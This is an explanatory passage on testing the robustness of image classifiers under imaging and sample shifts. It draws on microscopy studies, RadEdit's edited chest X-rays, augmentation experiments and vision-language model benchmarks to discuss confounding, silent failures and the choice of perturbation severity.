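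### Wrong sizes and biased brightness

Measured sizes can be wrong even when the outlines are perfect. If a microscope magnifies 1.2 times more than its software assumes, every measured area is 44% too large. Cells whose area had actually grown by 44% would have the same outlines, but their measured areas would be correct. The laboratory may not be able to tell these two cases apart from the image alone, so it has to check the pixel size against a ruler slide. A wrong scale doesn't change the DNA ratio, because it multiplies both lengths by the same factor.

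Differences in brightness can also come from either the sample or the imaging. *A study of real-world micrograph data quality and machine learning model robustness* (2021) examined thousands of pictures from scanning electron microscopes, which build an image by moving a beam of electrons across a surface. The samples were solids made by pressing molecular materials together. Pixel values varied with the structure of the material, which helps determine its strength, but also with the condition of the microscope, which has no effect on the material's strength.

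The study trained models to predict how much pressure each solid could withstand before failing. Some models received numerical summaries of the images, and another learned directly from the pixels. Brightness differences from the instrument consistently made the predictions worse. Intensity normalisation, which adjusts images to a common brightness range, made the models more robust, but the instrument's effect was difficult to remove completely.

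Normalising brightness is difficult partly because it can remove real differences between samples along with imaging errors. Suppose that at the standard setting, pictures of material A have an average brightness of 100 and those of material B an average of 120. If the detector amplifies everything by 1.2 one day, material A also comes out at 120. Scaling every picture to an average of 100 cancels the amplification, but it also removes the real difference between A and B. If brightness helps to predict strength, the model loses useful information. A laboratory could instead photograph a reference sample at every session. If the reference is 1.2 times too bright, dividing that session's pictures by 1.2 corrects the error and keeps the difference between the materials.

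A brightness perturbation on its own has the same limitation. It can show that a strength predictor is sensitive to brightness, but the predictor may need some of that sensitivity to predict strength.

### Neighbouring cells

A model can make errors even when the object of interest and the microscope stay the same. Programs that analyse single cells usually receive a small crop centred on one cell, with parts of other cells around it. In *Representation Learning Methods for Single-Cell Microscopy are Confounded by Background Cells* (2025), Gupta, Moses and Lu tested whether those neighbours matter. The task was to determine from pictures of yeast where in the cell a protein had gathered, for instance in the nucleus.

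In one study, researchers made synthetic crops that kept the protein's location in the central cell fixed and swapped the background. The neighbouring cells had the protein in the same place as the central cell in some crops and in a different place in others. None of three leading models was robust to the swap, and accuracy was up to 15.8% lower when the protein's location in the neighbours differed from that in the central cell.

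If neighbouring cells usually match, a model scores higher on an ordinary test set by using them as a clue. This reliance becomes a problem when a biologist wants to know the fraction of cells with the protein in the nucleus, because the cells in one picture then differ. Gupta and colleagues found that the models' sensitivity to neighbours could affect such estimates.

Simulated overexposure and uneven illumination would not reveal that a model relies on neighbouring cells, since both leave those cells in place. Zooming in could give a misleading result because it pushes the neighbours out of view. A model that relied on them might then lose accuracy because they are missing, not because the central cell is larger. A tester can separate the two effects by blanking out the neighbours in both the original and the zoomed crops.

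### Editing one region of an X-ray

In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) built a tool for editing X-rays while leaving selected parts unchanged. It uses a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to remove noise from images step by step. They trained the model on 487,680 chest X-rays and descriptions of them.

To edit an X-ray, the software first adds noise to it and records the values needed to rebuild the original. It then removes the noise, guided by a new description such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a phrase radiologists use for a normal chest. At each step, the network estimates the noise both with the description (*c*) and without it (*u*), and two masks control what happens next.

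Inside the edit mask, the software uses an exaggerated version of the description's effect:

noise estimate = *u* + 15(*c* − *u*)

It uses *u* everywhere else, so the description has no direct influence there. It also restores the original content inside the keep mask after each step. Areas outside both masks can change slightly, which helps the edited region blend in.

The keep mask is needed because the diffusion model has learned to associate a pneumothorax with its treatment. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. The two often appear together in the training images, so a request to remove the pneumothorax may remove the drain as well.

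Pérez-García and colleagues ran three tests, each named after a kind of shift in Castro and colleagues' scheme. In each test, they compared a model trained on a narrow or biased collection with one trained on more suitable images. The scores for COVID-19 and pneumothorax are percent accuracies, while those for lung outlines are Dice scores, which measure overlap and equal 100 for a perfect match.

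| Edit | Biased model, original images | Biased model, edited images | Better-trained model, original images | Better-trained model, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove COVID-19, keep signs of the hospital | 99.1 | 5.5 | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| Remove pneumothorax, keep chest drain | 93.3 | 17.9 | 93.7 | 81.7 |
| Add fluid in the lungs | 97.4 | 93.8 | 95.5 | 93.9 |
| Add a pacemaker | 97.4 | 85.0 | 95.5 | 87.3 |
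| Add consolidation (filled air spaces) | 97.4 | 85.9 | 95.5 | 88.1 |

The edit in the COVID-19 experiment removes signs of the disease without changing the imaging, although the group describes the experiment as a test of acquisition shift. In training, all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another. The biased classifier had learned to recognise the source from features such as the letters that mark left and right. After the edit, the classifier still labelled almost all of the 2,774 X-rays positive.

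Brightening the X-rays would probably not have exposed this reliance, because the letters would stay readable. A perturbation test changes the imaging for healthy and sick patients alike, so it can leave a misleading link between the hospital and the diagnosis intact. The greenhouses in the strawberry study created the same kind of link.

The fall from 99.1% to 5.5% overstates the general loss of accuracy, since the edited set contains no positive cases and a classifier that always predicted "no COVID-19" would score 100% on it. The better-trained classifier, which learned from positive and negative X-rays from the same source, had similar accuracy on the edited images. This suggests that the edits did remove most signs of the disease.

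In the pneumothorax test, the biased classifier had learned to rely on the drain. The original test set had only 16 X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax, too few for a precise estimate. At 18% accuracy, the standard error on 16 images would be about 10 percentage points. Editing provided more than 600 such images. Rueckel and colleagues had earlier found the same weakness using unaltered X-rays. A classifier that relies on drains could be even more dangerous for patients who have a pneumothorax but no drain, since they are still waiting for treatment.

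The lung test comes closest to a plain change in the sample. The biased model, trained mostly on healthy lungs, left the lung behind the pacemaker out of its outline. The better-trained model lost fewer points, but partly because it started lower. On the edited images, it was only 0.1 to 2.3 points ahead.

Simulating a sample shift needs more care with labels than brightening an image does. Pérez-García and colleagues also added fluid with a method that doesn't use masks, which moved the edges of the lungs but left the reference outlines in place. The better-trained model scored 80.1 on these images, compared with 93.9 on images edited with masks and the same way of adding noise, so nearly 14 points of apparent failure came from the editing. For the same reason, the group could not test an enlarged heart, which would change the correct outline of the lungs. A tester also has to suspect a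 particular weakness before designing the edit.

### Errors that nobody notices

An error does less damage if the model reports low confidence and a person checks the answer. A silent failure is a wrong answer given with enough confidence to avoid that check. Misleading clues may seem more likely than poor imaging to cause silent failures, because a blurred picture offers little evidence for any diagnosis, while a chest drain is easy to recognise. A classifier that relies on the drain to identify pneumothorax could therefore be wrong with high confidence.

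The evidence does not support a neat division between errors from the imaging and errors from the sample. RadEdit reports its results as accuracies, which don't measure how confident the classifiers were. Under simulated overexposure, the strawberry networks' accuracy was close to chance and their confidence scores were far from their accuracy, so changes in imaging can also cause silent failures.

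A laboratory can measure the rate of silent failures, which are wrong answers that no expert checks. Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 images and an expert checks the 300 least confident answers. If 35 of the other 700 are wrong, 5% of the unchecked answers are silent failures. Calculating this rate separately for a change of instrument and a change of sample would show whether the same confidence threshold is safe for both.

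### Separating the two causes

Images from a new laboratory usually involve both new instruments and new samples. *aiSEGcell* presents a network that finds nuclei in unstained images, and tests it on a new type of human blood progenitor cell, imaged by a new experimenter on a new microscope. The cell signals measured with the network's outlines were similar to those measured with reference outlines, so there is little need to separate the effects of these changes, although two of them could in principle cancel. If the network had failed, the test could not have shown whether the cells, the experimenter or the microscope caused the failure.

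Imaging and sample effects can also be mixed within one laboratory. *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* notes that cells often grow differently along the edges of a culture plate, and that images can cluster by plate or date instead of by treatment. If a laboratory puts all its treated cells on one plate and photographs them on one day, it cannot separate the effect of the treatment from the effects of the plate or that day's lamp setting. The review recommends comparing matched samples across batches.

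A crossed design applies this idea to instruments and samples. The laboratory takes specimens of two types and photographs each one on the same two microscopes. In this invented example, a classifier was trained on familiar cells from microscope A, and the scores are its accuracies in percent.

| | Microscope A | Microscope B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar cells | 92 | 84 |
| New cells | 86 | 70 |

A laboratory that tested only new cells on microscope B would see the score fall by 22 points without knowing why. The other two scores show that changing only the microscope lowers the score by 8 points, and changing only the cells lowers it by 6. These separate drops add up to 14 points, so combining the changes lowers the score by a further 8. The new cells might be dimmer, for example, and microscope B noisier, so that faint details remain visible after either change but not after both.

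Because of this extra loss, the microscope's effect depends on which cells are used. Switching microscopes lowers the score by 8 points with familiar cells and 16 with new ones, an average of 12. Switching cells lowers it by 6 points on microscope A and 14 on microscope B, an average of 10. The averages add up to the full 22 points, but a laboratory that only uses the new cells should plan for a loss of 16 points when it replaces its microscope.

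The extra loss is also harder to measure than the individual scores. With 400 independent images for each combination, the four accuracies would have standard errors of 1.4 to 2.3 points. The extra loss would have a standard error of about 3.7 points, so its true value could easily be 2 points or 14. Photographing the same specimens on both microscopes narrows this range, as does scoring clean and altered copies of the same images in a perturbation test.

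A few precautions keep other shifts out of the comparison. Fluorescent dyes fade with each exposure, so half the specimens should go to microscope B first. One person should label each specimen once, preferably from the clearer picture, and the laboratory should transfer those labels to the other picture so that differences in image quality can't affect them. The laboratory can also train a separate network on the new cells, as Kalinin and colleagues did with their stem cells, to check whether the new cells are simply harder to classify.

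Some subjects cannot be imaged on two instruments. Living cells may change between photographs, and repeating a patient's chest X-ray just to test a classifier would mean extra radiation. As a partial substitute, Playout and colleagues compared their DNA program's measurements with human measurements for two makes of microscope absent from its training. A real difference between samples would affect both sets of measurements. The program followed the same trends as the human measurements. Its ratios already tended to be somewhat higher than the human ones on the original microscope, and on the two new makes the difference was larger, though still slight. Human measurements are an imperfect control because poor images can mislead people too.

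The crossed design also allows a fairer judgement of a perturbation test. Suppose the laboratory alters its pictures of familiar cells from microscope A to match the exposure, shading and pixel size of microscope B, and the classifier's score falls by 7 points. The simulation was nearly right, because the real change of microscope lowered the score for those cells by 8 points. The total fall of 22 is the wrong comparison, since it also includes the effect of new cells. To predict the score for new cells on microscope B, the laboratory should apply the same alteration to pictures of new cells from microscope A. The score would then start from 86% instead of 92%, and the simulation might reproduce the extra loss.

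## Does a good score show robustness or familiarity with the test?

A network may lose no accuracy on brightened test images because its developer already brightened its training images in the same way. Developers call this augmentation. Each time the training program uses an image, it randomly alters the pixels, for instance by multiplying their values by a factor between 0.7 and 1.5, and keeps the label. Over many rounds, the same cell appears at many brightness levels with the same label. A feature that changes with brightness then leads to errors, so training reduces its influence.

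The network may still perform poorly on a new instrument. Suppose a new microscope produces brighter and blurrier images. A network trained without augmentation loses 10 points on them, 4 because of the brightness and 6 because of the blur, and it loses the same 4 points on artificially brightened images. If the developer retrains it with random brightness changes, the loss on brightened images may fall to zero while the loss on the new microscope falls only to 6, so the brightness test no longer gives any warning of the real loss.

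### From one distortion to another

In 2018, training on one kind of distortion seemed to help with little else. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained separate versions of ResNet-50 on greyscale, low-contrast, noisy and other altered photographs, to sort them into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. The networks did better than human volunteers on the distortions they were trained on, though the volunteers saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. The training sometimes helped the networks slightly on other distortions and sometimes made them perform worse.

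The clearest failure involved two kinds of noise that look much alike to a person. Uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on either one scored close to chance (6.25%) on the other.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained two networks on eight kinds of picture each, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. These networks did well on all eight, but scored only 11–14% on the missing noise, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it. Part of the gap for uniform noise may exist because the group added that noise to greyscale pictures at 30% contrast, whereas the networks had mostly trained on one change at a time.

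Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that training on one kind of image change helps with another when the two produce similar-looking pictures. In one experiment, networks trained on pictures made by overlaying shifted copies of a photograph did better on motion blur, although none had trained on blur, because the overlaid copies look blurred.

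To measure likeness, they applied each alteration *t* to a sample of images and recorded how it changed the values in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network. If *h*(*x*) is the list of those values for image *x*, then

*f*(*t*) = average of *h*(*t*(*x*)) − *h*(*x*) over the sample

An augmentation scheme produces many random alterations *a*. Its distance from a test corruption *c* is that of the closest one:

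distance = smallest value of ‖*f*(*a*) − average *f*(*c*)‖

They used the closest alteration instead of the average because a few similar training images can be enough to keep errors low. When they trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, errors on impulse noise stayed low unless almost none of the training images contained it.

Mintun and colleagues then compared 512 augmentation schemes, covering every combination of nine simple edits, on small photographs in ten categories. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions, but not for brightness. They suggest that brightness already varies so much between images that their distance measure represents it poorly, so the measure may not be a good way to judge how well a training scheme covers overexposure.

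The group also made 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that were least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the strengths so that an ordinary network made about as many errors on the new set as on the old one. The table gives error rates in percent for ResNet-50.

| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise added in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 |
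| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix each lower error on ImageNet-C by about 9 points. On the new corruptions, AugMix still lowers error by 5.3 points, but Patch Gaussian lowers it by only 1.1. The new corruptions were probably not just harder, because five robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent rise in errors.

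Mintun and colleagues recommend dividing corruptions as developers divide images, using some kinds for tuning and dissimilar kinds for the final test. *MNIST-C* (2019), a benchmark of handwritten digits, used augmentation experiments to choose 15 corruptions from 31 candidates, and simple augmentation could not solve the resulting test. Such choices make a test harder to pass through familiarity, but they don't make the corruptions more like real defects.

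### Models trained on pictures from the web

Although a developer can list the edits in a training program, nobody has a full list of the defects in a huge collection of web pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that such collections already contain the ImageNet-C corruptions, so a good score may no longer show that a model can handle something new. They searched LAION-400M, a set of web images, and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and compressed pictures. The web images were also closer to ImageNet-C (about 40 on a version of the Fréchet distance) than to the group's new benchmark (about 70).

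The search shows that such pictures exist, but not how many there are or whether they caused the good scores. That explanation is still plausible, because the networks needed so few similar images in the experiment with impulse noise.

The new benchmark uses six distortions that should be rare on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of tiny pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid. To check that the distorted images were still recognisable, Li and colleagues retrained a large network on them. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on the mosaics and from 25% to 67% on the stickers, but fell from 99.8% to 99.2% on undistorted photographs. Familiarity with a test can therefore raise a model's score substantially without making it better at recognising ordinary photographs.

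Familiarity doesn't fully explain the good scores, however. Before any such retraining, the best model averaged 67.5% on the six distortions, compared with 55.2% for the best human volunteer. On the grid of bright and dark squares, the distortion closest to uneven lighting, the top model score was 98.6% and the top human score was 63.4%. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models really have become better at handling unexpected pictures. The old and new benchmarks also ranked 40 models similarly, with a Kendall's τ of 0.66, meaning about 83% of pairs were in the same order, so a partly familiar test can still be useful for comparing models.

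Newer vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, generally lose little accuracy when brightness changes. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models from four families on MMBench, whose questions depend heavily on the image. Strong darkening lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on average, though darkening does not test overexposure. A weak "glass blur", which shuffles neighbouring pixels, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, and an edit called upsampling lowered it by up to 34.

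In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions that came with pictures or video, sound and text. Strong exposure changes lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points on average, compared with about 11 for noise.

A model can also lose little because it hardly needs the picture. Saxena and colleagues therefore ask the same questions without images and calculate

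relative loss = (clean score − altered score) / (clean score − score without images)

Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, scored 31.5% on the MMMU-Pro benchmark with images and 24.4% without them. Images therefore added 7.1 points, and a 2-point drop would remove 28% of that gain. On MMBench, images add 48 points to the same model's score, so a 2-point drop would remove only 4% of the gain.

These results don't establish why current models tolerate brightness changes. *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark of scientific questions, suggests that extensive augmentation may have contributed to the robustness of some vision-language models, but it doesn't test this with a controlled comparison. Saxena and colleagues instead propose that these models tolerate brightness changes because they divide an image into patches, whose spatial structure stays intact when the brightness changes. A direct test would be to train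 the same model with and without varied brightness.

Microscopy networks may differ from both kinds of model. The web contains many overexposed photographs but presumably few phase-contrast images of stem cells. A network trained from scratch on one microscope's images has no such variety in its training data unless its developer adds it.

### Training for the defect that occurs

If a laboratory knows that its lamp sometimes overexposes the cells, it has good reason to train its network on overexposed images. Familiarity with the test is then useful, provided that the simulated defect resembles the real one. The seed experiment was encouraging, because networks trained partly on digitally resized images of seeds did far better on seeds photographed at other magnifications.

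Di Salvo and colleagues use their medical corruptions in both training and testing. For each training image, their software picks one corruption or none, then draws a strength between the mildest and strongest test settings. A test at a brightness factor of 1.5, for example, falls in the middle of the range used in training.

A ResNet-18 trained without augmentation had an average AUC of 84.1 (out of 100) on corrupted images from the 12 datasets. The table shows how much each kind of training added to that score.

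| Training | Average of 12 datasets | Blood cells | Tissue microscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the test corruptions | +9.2 | +2.1 | +9.3 |
| Only corruptions from other categories | +4.0 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| RandAugment (general-purpose edits) | +3.9 | +1.3 | +0.8 |

In the middle row, each network was tested on a type of corruption it had not trained on. A network tested on blur, for example, had trained on noise, colour changes and other corruptions. More than half of the average gain disappeared, and for tissue microscopy nearly all of it did. The remaining gain was about the same as the gain from RandAugment. That comparison is a little unfair to the medical corruptions, because RandAugment also changes brightness and contrast, so it partly overlapped with the test.

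Di Salvo and colleagues acknowledge that the 9.2 points might seem an overestimate, but think they show where targeted training works best. That is reasonable for a hospital whose images have those defects. But the experiment used only simulated defects, so it can't show whether the training would help with real ones.

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) checked this with a real camera in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They displayed ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with different camera settings, with the room lights on and off. They then retrained ResNet-50 in several ways on about 1,000 pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent.

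| Retraining | Ordinary images | ImageNet-C | Camera photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping only | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| With colour edits, AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| With half the images replaced by camera photographs | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |

The digital edits added 6.4 points on ImageNet-C but nothing on the camera photographs. Training on camera photographs added 6.2 points on other photographs of the same kind. Familiarity helped here too, because the training and test photographs shared a camera, screen and room, although the pictures and most settings differed. This familiarity may be enough for a laboratory with one microscope, but a company that sells software to many laboratories would need to test it on other instruments.

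Another result from the same study supports using digital edits. A ready-made ResNet-50 whose developers had used AugMix and DeepAugment scored 61.4% on camera photographs, 11 percentage points more than an ordinary ResNet-50. Baek and colleagues list it as also having trained on a larger image collection, so the edits may not account for the whole gain. It is also possible that such edits help when a developer uses them throughout training, but not in a brief retraining on 1,000 pictures.

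### How strong should the perturbation be?

Even a well-chosen perturbation can favour the wrong model if it is unrealistically strong or weak. In this invented example, model A trained on moderately brightened images and model B trained on a wider range of brightening. The scores are accuracies in percent.

| Brightness factor | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (unaltered) | 93 | 90 |
| 1.2 | 92 | 88 |
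| 1.5 | 84 | 85 |
| 1.7 | 66 | 80 |

A scores higher than B at 1.2, where both models stay close to their ordinary scores, but B scores 14 points higher at 1.7. B also has the higher average across the three severities, and therefore the lower corruption error. But if 90% of a laboratory's images resemble the 1.2 setting, 8% the 1.5 setting and 2% the 1.7 setting, the weighted average is 90.8% for A and 87.6% for B. That laboratory should choose A unless errors on its few very bright images are especially serious.

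Two models' scores can change order as the overexposure becomes more severe. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) compares versions of a vision-language model on questions about degraded pictures. One version leads another by 0.7 points at overexposure severity 2 and trails it by 0.3 at severity 3, although margins this small may be due to chance.

**Fixed ladders** make studies easy to compare, and testers can't adjust them to flatter a model. But their levels need not match the conditions in which a model is used, as with the single strength that Stammel and colleagues applied to every scanner. A higher level isn't always a harder test either. Saxena and colleagues found that weak glass blur sometimes hurt performance more than strong glass blur. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity*, one version's accuracy rose from 56.8% to 60.5% as overexposure increased. Overexposure is unlikely to have helped that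 much, so the questions at the different severities may not have been equally hard.

If testers try many distortion strengths and report only the worst result, part of the drop in score may be due to chance. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) avoids this in its tests of GLM-5.3, a vision-language model. It first tries a range of settings, including brightness factors of 1.10, 1.25 and 1.50, then selects two severe levels for a separate confirmation test.

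**Human performance** is another way to set a limit on distortion, so that a model isn't blamed for errors on images with no usable information. Li and colleagues increased their distortions until either people or a standard network could only guess. Kang and colleagues had people check the altered pictures and removed those that nobody could interpret. At the strongest brightness setting, the checkers rejected 52% of the pictures. The rest were probably easier than average, which may be why Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared to gain 0.7 points from that change. The checkers rejected less than 12% of the pictures with altered exposure, so the small drops in score for exposure are more trustworthy.

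However, people and models don't fail at the same point. Baek and colleagues found that the best camera settings for a network sometimes produced pictures so light that people struggled to recognise the object. For virtual staining, a limit based on what people can see hardly makes sense, because a person can't see CD29 in an unstained image even under perfect lighting.

**Instrument settings** give severity a physical meaning. Baek and colleagues varied the exposure time (1/4, 1/60 or 1/1000 of a second), aperture and sensor sensitivity in their test photographs. But a camera may allow settings that no sensible user would choose. The longest exposure lets in 250 times as much light as the shortest, even with the other two settings unchanged. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* therefore sorts these photographs by how well its 44 classifiers did on development images.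 Conditions with an average accuracy of at least 40% count as mild, and those below 20% as extreme.

None of these studies bases its range on records of ordinary use, though such records would help answer a laboratory's question more directly. A laboratory could measure the background brightness in its last 200 imaging sessions and compare it with the training images. If 95% of sessions fell between 0.85 and 1.25 times the usual brightness, it could test those two factors and add 1.5 as a safety margin. Exposure times alone would be a poor guide, because an operator may lengthen the exposure to make up for an ageing lamp without making the picture brighter. Leaving out images rejected as too bright would make overexposure look rarer and milder than it is, so the laboratory should include any it still has.
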